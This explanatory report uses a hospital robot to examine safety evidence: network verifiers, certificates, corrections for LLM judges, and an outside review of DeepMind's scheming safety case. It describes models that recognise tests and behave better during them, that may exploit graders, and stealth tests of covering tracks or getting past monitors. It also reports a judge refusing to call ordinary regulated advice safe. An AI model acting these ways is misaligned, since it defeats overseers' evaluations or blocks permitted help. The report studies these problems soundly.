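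Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for tools that attempt this, each with a known correct answer. For a small network like the robot's, the maker could more simply restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced values, as Jia and Rinard also suggest. The order of addition then makes no difference, as long as the calculation stays within the range the computer can represent exactly.

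The competition's organisers have also had to deal with rounding. They used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 they checked inputs without tolerance and specified the exact software version that ran each network. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases could still differ on another system.

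### Counterexamples planted in advance

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. To look for them, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to make mistakes on inputs chosen in advance but behave well on nearby inputs, so that the usual search methods would miss the mistakes. After discarding any that strong searches could find, they had 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reported a proof in any of these cases had to be wrong.

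Three well-known verifiers have reported false results. The 2023 version of Marabou did so in 29 cases, including 19 of the 20 that involved vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported up to ten false proofs, depending on their settings, all for networks with average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its average. Both tools used a software library that assumed neighbouring patches never overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did.

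This was a common-cause failure. Someone who checked α,β-CROWN's result with NeuralSAT would have seen two separately developed verifiers both return a false proof. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The tools returned no false results for most of the other networks, but planted counterexamples can reveal only the bugs they trigger.

### Verifiers that produce certificates

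Some verifiers produce certificates for their proofs, as SAT solvers do. The certificate has to record every case and why that case is impossible.

In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), suppose the claim is that y never reaches 1.5. The verifier assumes the opposite and splits on the sign of x. If x is at least 0, three inequalities have to hold:

- y − x ≤ 0, because y equals x in this case;
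- x − 1 ≤ 0, because x is at most 1;
- 1.5 − y ≤ 0, because of the assumption.

Adding the inequalities gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The certificate records a multiplier for each inequality, here 1, so the checker needs only multiplication and addition. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The case where x is negative works the same way.

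*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac et al., 2022) adds certificates of this type to Marabou and presents a checker for them. In the paper's experiments, the checker rejected the reasoning for 77 cases, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. Without certificates, nobody would have known that this reasoning was unjustified. The certificates don't cover the simplifications Marabou makes before starting the proof, so those remain part of the trusted base.

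The checker was also an ordinary program and could have bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote another checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it is sound. This deals with bugs in both the verifier and the checker, but not with rounding in the robot, because the proof is still about an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic.

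Lean may help to close that gap. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) defines a network once in Lean and uses the same definition to run it, analyse it and check certificates from outside tools. It also makes explicit the assumptions about rounding and about the boundary with outside software. However, Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash a proof assistant.

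Certificates can also be enormous, because their size depends on the number of cases. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), that number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove unnecessary steps, which shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average.

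Proving the verifier correct once would avoid storing a certificate for every result. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) gives such a proof for the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides the input range into pieces. A full verifier has many more parts, and changes to any of them could require new proofs.

Certificates matter more now that AI can write verifiers. Two researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers, but the SobolBox result shows how little the competition can reveal about false proofs. Ladner and colleagues name certificates for all proofs as a long-term goal of the competition.

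### Language models

Proofs about language models cover much less than proofs about image classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and for a larger version. The guarantees cover how attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to one another, behaves in the first layers, but not what the model writes.

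*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studies classifiers that screen text for harmful content, including one based on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. For the GPT-2 classifier, the verifier looked for guarantees that held throughout whole regions of harmful text, as represented inside the model, and found counterexamples instead. The paper then used a statistical model of harmful text to calculate how much of it each classifier was certain to catch:

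| Classifier based on | Usual threshold | More cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 80% |

The more cautious threshold presumably also blocks more harmless text. These percentages are guarantees about the statistical model, so they are reliable in practice only to the extent that the model matches what people type.

The best current language models are probably thousands of times larger than GPT-2. Faster verifiers would help with larger models, but a proof that a model never gives an unsafe reply would still need a formal definition of "unsafe."

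### Proofs about average performance

A safety case often has to establish how frequently a network is right, which is different from whether it tolerates noise around one input. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a program can run the network on all of them and count the correct answers. This count proves how accurate the network is, but checking every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, and each additional number multiplies that by 64.

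In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the network works. They trained very small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then studied the weights to find out how the transformers did it. Such a network might attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can then guarantee a minimum accuracy by checking that the attention is strong enough and the copying accurate enough, without running the network on every input.

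The method also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a more faithful account of the mechanism leads to a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof, or both. A convincing explanation that yields a guaranteed accuracy close to zero has probably missed something important. Such a test is unusual in research on network internals, where it can be hard to tell whether a plausible explanation is correct.

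So far the method has worked only on toy problems, and Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as small errors with no apparent structure. An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, and a proof has to assume that whatever is left over does as much harm as possible. For example, 1,000 leftover errors of 0.01 each add up to 10 in the worst case, but typically to only about 0.3 if their signs are random and independent. In a larger network, the worst-case error can quickly grow so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

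### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, proposes using estimates instead of worst-case bounds. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that would take a mathematical quantity and an argument about it, and return a best estimate. The estimator would treat quantities as independent until the argument gave a reason not to. For the 1,000 leftover errors, it would estimate a total of about 0.3 in size, and would revise this if someone pointed out that most of the errors had the same sign.

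Mathematicians already use heuristic arguments, for example to estimate how many prime numbers of a certain form exist. Similar arguments about a neural network's structure could give a rough estimate of how often it fails in ways too rare to appear in tests. But unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a new observation even if every step was reasonable.

Knight and Leveson's 27 programs showed that the presumption of independence is also risky in engineering. A heuristic estimator would have predicted too few joint failures until someone pointed out that some inputs were harder than others. A safety case that used such an estimate would need evidence that people had searched hard for correlations and that similar estimates had been accurate.

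Nobody has built a satisfactory estimator yet. The 2022 paper presents a simple method for networks of additions and multiplications, then explains why the method is inadequate. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the Alignment Research Center argues that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could then correct them. The paper also describes obstacles to building an accurate estimator that satisfies formal versions of this principle. For now, heuristic arguments are a research programme, and a regulator could not accept them as evidence.

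### Noise and unfamiliar objects

The certificate for the robot's distance network limits how far noise can move an estimate, but it does not show that the original estimate was correct. A network that always output "2 metres" would pass every test of this type, however much noise the test allowed, but a robot relying on it would not detect that it was about to hit someone.

If d is the true distance, the error on a noisy reading x′ satisfies

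|f(x′) − d| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − d|.

The certificate limits only the first term on the right, and only for noise around the recorded readings the maker chose. Evidence about the second term must come from elsewhere, such as tape measurements. If the certificate's limit is 5 centimetres and measurements show that the estimates for clean readings are within 10 centimetres of the truth, the total error could be as much as 15 centimetres. The robot needs 0.87 metres to stop on a wet floor, so it would have to brake when the estimate fell to 1.02 metres rather than 0.9.

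Neither limit covers an object unlike those in the recordings. A drip stand is thin and shiny, and the network might miss it and estimate the distance to the wall 3 metres behind. That estimate could be stable under noise and still be wrong. Making ε large enough to include drip stands wouldn't help, because the permitted inputs would then also include empty corridors, for which the right answer is 3 metres.

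A certificate may not cover even small movements of the robot. One test in the competition checks whether a network still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in about 7 microseconds.

A proof about every scene of a certain type would be more useful. Engineers could do this for the aircraft networks because the networks' five inputs have clear meanings, such as the distance to the other aircraft. But nobody can define "a drip stand in a corridor" as a range of pixel values. Another test in the competition works around this with a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, so that the verifier can check whether the estimated distance matches the given one. Of 21 properties,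 the best tools proved eight and found counterexamples to 12.

The robot's maker could train a similar generator on hospital corridors. The proof would then cover every picture the generator can produce within the chosen limits, but it would cover drip stands only if the generator can produce realistic pictures of them. Before relying on the proof, the maker should put real drip stands, wheelchairs and half-open glass doors in the robot's path and check its estimates of their distance.

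## How far to trust machine-learned judges of safety

The robot's maker has a proof about the brakes and a certificate for the distance network, but nothing similar for the replies to spoken commands. A language model graded all 10,000 replies and flagged eight as unsafe, or 0.08%, just under the claimed limit of 0.1%.

A proof checker that accepts a bad proof has a bug that someone can find and fix, but a learned judge can be wrong without any bug, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. The judge can explain its verdicts, but Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* that such explanations often come after the fact and may not describe what produced the verdict. The maker therefore has to measure how often the judge is wrong.

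### Correcting the judge's score

Two numbers describe a judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". Its sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe responses that it flags. If the true share of unsafe responses is r, then on average

observed rate = s × r + f × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

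Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classic way to estimate how common something is when the measurements contain errors. Suppose the robot's judge catches half of the unsafe responses and raises a false alarm on 1 safe response in 10,000. Then

r = (0.08% − 0.01%) / (50% − 0.01%) ≈ 0.14%.

On this estimate, the log contains 14 unsafe responses. The judge caught seven of them, missed the other seven, and flagged one safe response by mistake. Its raw score is consistent with the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses are unsafe, but the corrected score is not.

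Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass mark. To support a claim that the unsafe rate is below a limit α, the observed rate has to be lower than

f + (s − f) × α

by a margin that allows for chance. Without the margin, the robot's pass mark is six flags in 10,000. With the margin for 95% confidence, the log could contain at most one, even if the maker knew s and f exactly. A perfect judge could have flagged four. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 25%, where there are plenty of failures to count. It is much harder to use at 0.1%.

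### Eight flags and a few human labels

Eight flagged responses give only an imprecise estimate. The judge's long-run flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.035% to 0.16%, which gives a corrected rate between 0.05% and 0.30%. The sensitivity is uncertain too. If people had labelled 20 responses as unsafe and the judge had caught 10 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate between 0.10% and 0.26%.

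Even finding 20 unsafe responses is difficult. At a rate of 0.14%, people would have to read about 14,000 responses, more than the whole log contains. The maker could write some unsafe responses and mix them in, but the judge may catch invented ones more easily than real ones. False alarms are easier to find than misses, because someone can read the eight flagged responses in a few minutes. The seven misses are among the other 9,992, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain none of them nearly half the time.

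Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine human and machine labels. It starts with the judge's rate on responses that only the judge has graded, then adds a correction from a random sample that people have graded as well. With 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe,

estimate = λ × (judge's rate on the rest) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) in the sample.

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. When λ is 0, the estimate uses human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone.

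Suppose people grade 1,000 of the robot's responses and find two unsafe, one of which the judge also flagged. The judge's other seven flags are among the remaining 9,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.078% + (0.2% − 0.1%), or about 0.18%. If people had found one more unsafe response that the judge missed, the estimate would be 0.28%, an increase as large as the limit itself.

Judges save more work when failures are common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad responses meets those conditions only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between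 chatbot answers, met the conditions, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses are unsafe, the robot's maker might do better without a judge. About 3,000 responses with none unsafe would be enough, and people could read them in 50 hours at a minute each.

If the maker uses a judge, it has to decide whether old measurements still apply. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample with the same share of unsafe responses as the log, so the maker can't add extra unsafe examples. The corrected-rate formula allows them, but it assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the labelled sample and the log.

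That assumption can fail badly when the system under assessment changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For the judge Mistral Large, the difference s − f was about 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The formula divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies every other error. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The maker should therefore measure the judge's error rates again after an update to the robot's speech model.

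### What studies of judges have found

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as judges by altering responses, some in ways that should change the verdict and others in ways that should not. In one test, the judges read records of AI agents at work, 16 edited to contain a violation and 16 to comply with the rules. People reviewed the edits.

| Judge | Violations missed | False alarms |
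|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Best group of three | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The best group of three did no better than the best single judge. The samples are tiny, though. A judge that catches 14 of 16 violations could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 62% to 98%. The judges are also older models, and newer ones may do better.

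Changes to spacing and indentation, which have nothing to do with safety, also affected the judges' verdicts. After these changes, the judges returned the expected verdict an average of 50% to 62% of the time on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Dev and colleagues used only ten samples from this benchmark, but the result is a good reason to test the robot's judge on the same reply in several layouts.

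Agreement between judges can look better than it is. If two judges each call 95% of responses safe at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also report a chance-corrected figure, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the responses to 356 queries. Some queries concerned violence, crime and similar harms, while others asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. On whether the English responses were safe, the judges agreed as follows:

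| Type of query | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, crime and similar harms | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

The corrected figure can be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same, but here the judges also differed over what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the second group unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also inconsistent across languages, marking a response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning.

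The robot's maker has to settle what counts as unsafe before it measures any judge. For example, people need to agree on whether it is unsafe for the robot to answer a visitor who asks whose medicine it is carrying.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports a larger comparison with human assessments, with more favourable results. It tested 37 models with five styles of instruction on 534 items across eight tasks, such as spotting harmful advice or malicious code. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters closely matched the human labels. One person supplied all the labels, so the study measures agreement with that person.

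About half of the items were bad, which makes a judge look much better than it would on the robot's log. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate would do well on such a set. In a log of 10,000 responses with 14 unsafe ones, it would flag about 13 of the unsafe responses and roughly 1,000 safe ones. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three of OpenAI's reasoning models because content filters blocked inputs that looked harmful. A filter like that could stop a judge from grading the responses that matter most.

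### Calling in people when judges disagree

Clegg and colleagues, who work at the University of York and a hospital in Bradford, explore a way to limit the damage from bad verdicts. In their example, one AI agent writes a risk assessment for a patient who is about to have an anaesthetic, and several specialist agents write their own. A judge compares them and gives the first agent a weighted score:

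- 30% for covering the risks that the specialists listed;
- 30% for including the critical ones;
- 20% for being correct and specific;
- 10% for putting the risks in the right order;
- 10% for recommending the right actions.

A weighted score can hide a serious omission. An assessment could leave out one risk in ten, a critical one, and still score 79 out of 100. The design therefore caps the score at 69 and sends the case to a person whenever a critical item is missing.

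This works only if a serious error shows up as a disagreement. Clegg and colleagues concede that it won't if both agents miss the same thing. Their example is bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable for years to high levels of oxygen. If neither the first agent nor the specialist notices it in the patient's record, the score may be high even though the anaesthetic may do serious harm. They did not measure how often this happens. They also found that parts of the score rested on vague instructions, such as one to "penalise" inaccuracies that didn't say by how much.

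Such a rule catches less when the models make the same errors. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe responses and their errors have the correlation of 0.36 from the earlier example, 4.2% of unsafe responses get past both. Another 11.5% get past only one judge, and people who review every disagreement can catch those. But if each judge misses half of the unsafe responses, as the robot's does, 34% get past both at the same correlation.

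The rule can also create a lot of work. If two judges agree only 74% of the time, people will have to review about 2,600 of the robot's 10,000 responses. They should also read a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, because the errors that the judges share appear only there.

### When the people are wrong

All these calculations assume the human labels are correct. Suppose people found 20 unsafe responses, of which the judge caught ten, but people and judge both missed another five. The judge's true sensitivity is then 40%, and the corrected rate rises from 0.14% to 0.18%. If people instead wrongly mark 1 safe response in 1,000 as unsafe, those mistakes alone are as frequent as the failures the maker is trying to rule out.

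People and machine-learned judges may differ most on safety. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents. In the telecom conversations, the human scores on two safety measures were three to six times as high as the judges' scores, while the scores for efficient use of turns nearly matched. The safety gap was smaller in the retail conversations.

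The human scores also had problems. Three people graded the conversations, and in one group their average scores for "safety recall" ranged from 0.78 to 1.04. Recall is normally a share, which can't exceed 1, so the top score may reflect a mistake in grading or calculation. For the robot's log, two people should label the same responses without seeing each other's answers or the judge's. Their disagreements would give the maker some idea of how far to trust the labels, but wouldn't show what both people missed.

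### When training rewards the judge's approval

A judge's sensitivity can change even if nobody modifies the judge. Suppose that of the 14 unsafe responses in the log, seven are blatant and the judge always catches them, while seven are subtle and it always misses them. The maker then trains the speech model until it stops giving blatantly unsafe responses. In the next log of 10,000, the judge's only flag is a false alarm, so the corrected rate is zero. But the log still contains seven subtly unsafe responses, and the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 50% to 0%.

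In this example the robot has at least become safer. The training could also make it less safe, because it rewards a subtly unsafe response as much as a safe one. As with the proof checkers, the maker can keep one judge out of the training and have people label new responses afterwards.

Frontier developers have started to look for signs of this problem. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports how the company tested the model, has a section on training transcripts in which the model appeared to be aware of a grader without mentioning it. Such awareness adds to the concern that a model is exploiting the grader's mistakes, but doesn't prove it.

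### When the model recognises a test

Even a perfect judge can grade only what a model does during the test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, always behaves safely in those, and behaves in the rest as it does in ordinary use. If its measured unsafe rate is 0.14%, its rate in ordinary use is 0.7%, five times as high. Better human labels would not reveal the difference, because the labels are already correct.

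Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 showed significantly more "verbalized evaluation awareness" than earlier models, meaning it more often said it was being tested. Developers can count such remarks, but they also have to worry that a model may recognise a test without saying so. The Mythos Preview card describes attempts to measure this unspoken awareness and to suppress it inside the model.

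One way to suppress a model's internal signal that it is being tested is to record its activity on two prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and subtract one record from the other. Researchers then use the difference to weaken the signal while the model runs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that a difference from a single pair of prompts worked where more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models had not. If a model behaves worse once the signal is weaker, its ordinary test results probably made it look better behaved than it is. But weakening the signal might also disturb something else in the model, so the result isn't conclusive.

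An easier option is for the robot's maker to record real commands on the ward, with permission, and compare the unsafe rate there with the rate in the test log. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the log, whether or not the model had recognised anything.

### Models that grade their successors

A frontier model's behaviour is too varied for people to grade all of it. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. Each session can contain dozens of conversations. An investigator model plays the user and supplies any tool results, and a separate judge model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 scales.

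A Claude model might be lenient when judging another Claude model. Anthropic tested this by telling judges that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether the score went up. *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, reports measurable favouritism in the older Claude Haiku 4.5, but less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. This suggests that the two newer models have little bias towards the Claude name, but the test does not measure whether they miss errors that they share with the model they are judging.

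Models also help to build the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company, under time pressure, used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic's openness but argues that the company acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. The objection is fair, but it is easier to answer than most doubts about judges because people can review software changes line by line.

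High audit scores don't settle how safe a model is. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Turning internal activity into text

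If a model's behaviour during tests may be misleading, developers can try to look at what happens inside it. Many already read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

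Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading words and producing them, into English. According to *Translating Claude Thoughts*, a summary of Anthropic's video on the method, the researchers check the text by having a separate copy of Claude turn it back into numbers. The closer these are to the original activations, the more faithful the text is supposed to be. When the researchers applied the tool to a well-known test in which Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the text indicated that Claude had recognised the situation as a simulation.

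A close match shows that the text carries the information in the numbers, but readers may still misunderstand it. Two models trained together could start using an ordinary phrase in an unusual sense without making the match any worse. The translator is also learned, so it needs the same measurements as a judge. Researchers could train a model to have a known hidden goal and count how often the text reveals it, then count how often the text describes such a goal in a model that has none.

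Anthropic already monitors deployed models with systems based on tools of this kind. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

They can still help find defeaters. If the text for many of the robot's replies mentioned a test, the maker would have a specific reason to doubt its log and could check the replies against real commands from the ward. The maker would learn much less from text that never mentioned a test, because it doesn't know how often the tool misses such a thought.

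## How frontier AI safety cases fare under outside review

The hospital now has a braking proof, a certificate for the distance network and a log that a language model has graded, and each leaves some doubt. The hospital has to decide whether the whole safety case is good enough, and the robot's maker is not the best judge of that because it wants to sell the robot. Frontier AI developers also write the safety cases for their own products, but outsiders have now examined cases from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

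### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for building and judging safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). People who use it do three things:

- They make a positive argument for the claim, and check that each step follows from the ones beneath it and that the evidence supports what rests on it.
- They search for defeaters, and record each one in the case along with their answer to it.
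- They estimate the doubt that remains, and someone with the authority to do so explicitly accepts it.

For the robot, the positive argument combines the braking proof with claims about the floor and the distance estimates. A wet floor is a defeater, and the hospital could answer it by keeping the robot out until the floor is dry. Some doubt remains because a cleaner might forget.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method, which scores a case as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters that people have found and x is the number they have resolved. A case with four defeaters, three of them resolved, scores 3|4. The score is easy to work out, but it gives a minor defeater, such as a misprint in the manual, as much weight as a hazard, such as a wet floor.

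Assurance 2.0 also lets assessors ask how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. One measure of the weight of evidence E for claim C is

log[P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

If a tool passes 99% of correct systems and 1% of faulty ones, a pass has a weight of about 2, using base-10 logarithms. If the tool passes half of the faulty ones, the weight is only 0.3. This measure ranks evidence in the same order as the one Rushby discusses, but it has the advantage that the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. If a claim starts at even odds, evidence with a weight of 1 raises them to 10 to 1, and a second, independent piece of equal weight raises them to 100 to 1. If the second piece only repeats the first, the odds stay at 10 to 1.

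### Adding up the doubts about the robot

Suppose the hospital's engineers put these figures on four doubts about the robot's safety case:

| Doubt | Chance that it is justified |
|---|---|
| The formal braking statement doesn't match the safety claim | 2% |
| The proof checker accepted a bad proof | 0.1% |
| The network verifier reported a false result | 1% |
| The learned judge missed too many unsafe replies | 15% |

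The chance that at least one of these doubts is justified can't be more than the sum of their probabilities, 18.1%, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the chance is 17.6%, and if they overlap as much as possible, it is 15%.

The sum assumes that no figure is too low, that the list of doubts is complete, and that the argument is valid, meaning that the robot is acceptably safe if none of the doubts is justified. The list is incomplete because it leaves out wet floors and drip stands. The engineers have no measured rate for most of the doubts, so the figures are largely judgement.

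The 18.1% is an upper limit on the chance that some part of the case fails, not the chance of an accident, and a bad reply to a visitor may matter much less than a collision. The total is more useful for deciding what to improve. Removing all doubt about the proof checker would lower the total only to 18%, while halving the doubt about the judge would lower it to 10.6%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and leaves open whether the probability this method produces is worth the effort. It also mentions a study in which at most two of 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a case.

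### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They argued roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about itself and its setting to make use of the knowledge.
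2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the necessary stealth or the necessary awareness.
3. So the model could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

This is called an inability argument. It is attractive because DeepMind did not have to show that the model had good intentions, which is much harder.

DeepMind supported its claim that the model would need stealth by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The evidence for the second step came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

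If severe harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks one of them is enough. But the case then depends heavily on the claim that both are required. If a model's instructions contain everything it needs, it could do harm without the situational awareness that DeepMind tested for.

### Four person-months of criticism

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a case for their own product tend to look for evidence that supports it.

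DeepMind's safety case lacked several basic definitions. It did not say how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case also left unclear whether its claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software around it, which matters because the right tools might let a model cover its tracks when it couldn't do so alone.

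The reviewers then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers concluded that access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls can be enough to cause severe harm.

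The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. The examples still count against DeepMind's argument because a saboteur could try to make a harmful change look like an honest mistake, but they don't show how often this would work or whether DeepMind's controls are as weak as the ones that failed.

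The evidence for the first step was weaker than DeepMind's labels suggested. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for its claim about human employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. DeepMind cited expert consensus for the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of its two sources also describes ways a model can go wrong without that awareness.

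### Eleven tests or three

The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests overlapped. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

The difference matters when someone adds up the evidence. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails each test 90% of the time, and a model with it fails 45% of the time. Each failure then doubles the odds that the model lacks awareness, which is a weight of 0.3. If the odds start out even, 11 independent failures raise them to about 2,000 to 1, but three raise them only to 8 to 1.

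A model might also fail because it lacks the persistence or skill with tools to change the file, even if it knows that it needs to, or it might fail on purpose. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. In those two, the model had to cover its tracks or get past a monitoring system. Another test measured whether models could sway people's decisions without detection, and current models succeeded 35% to 56% of the time.

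The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. They did not give probabilities in the main text because these would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing.

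Two members of the team did this weighing and found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". This suggests that the formula is useful mainly because it prompts reviewers to ask how likely a result would be if the claim were false. Reviewers who ask this will often think of another explanation for the result, even if nobody can put a reliable number on the answer.

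### How fair the review was

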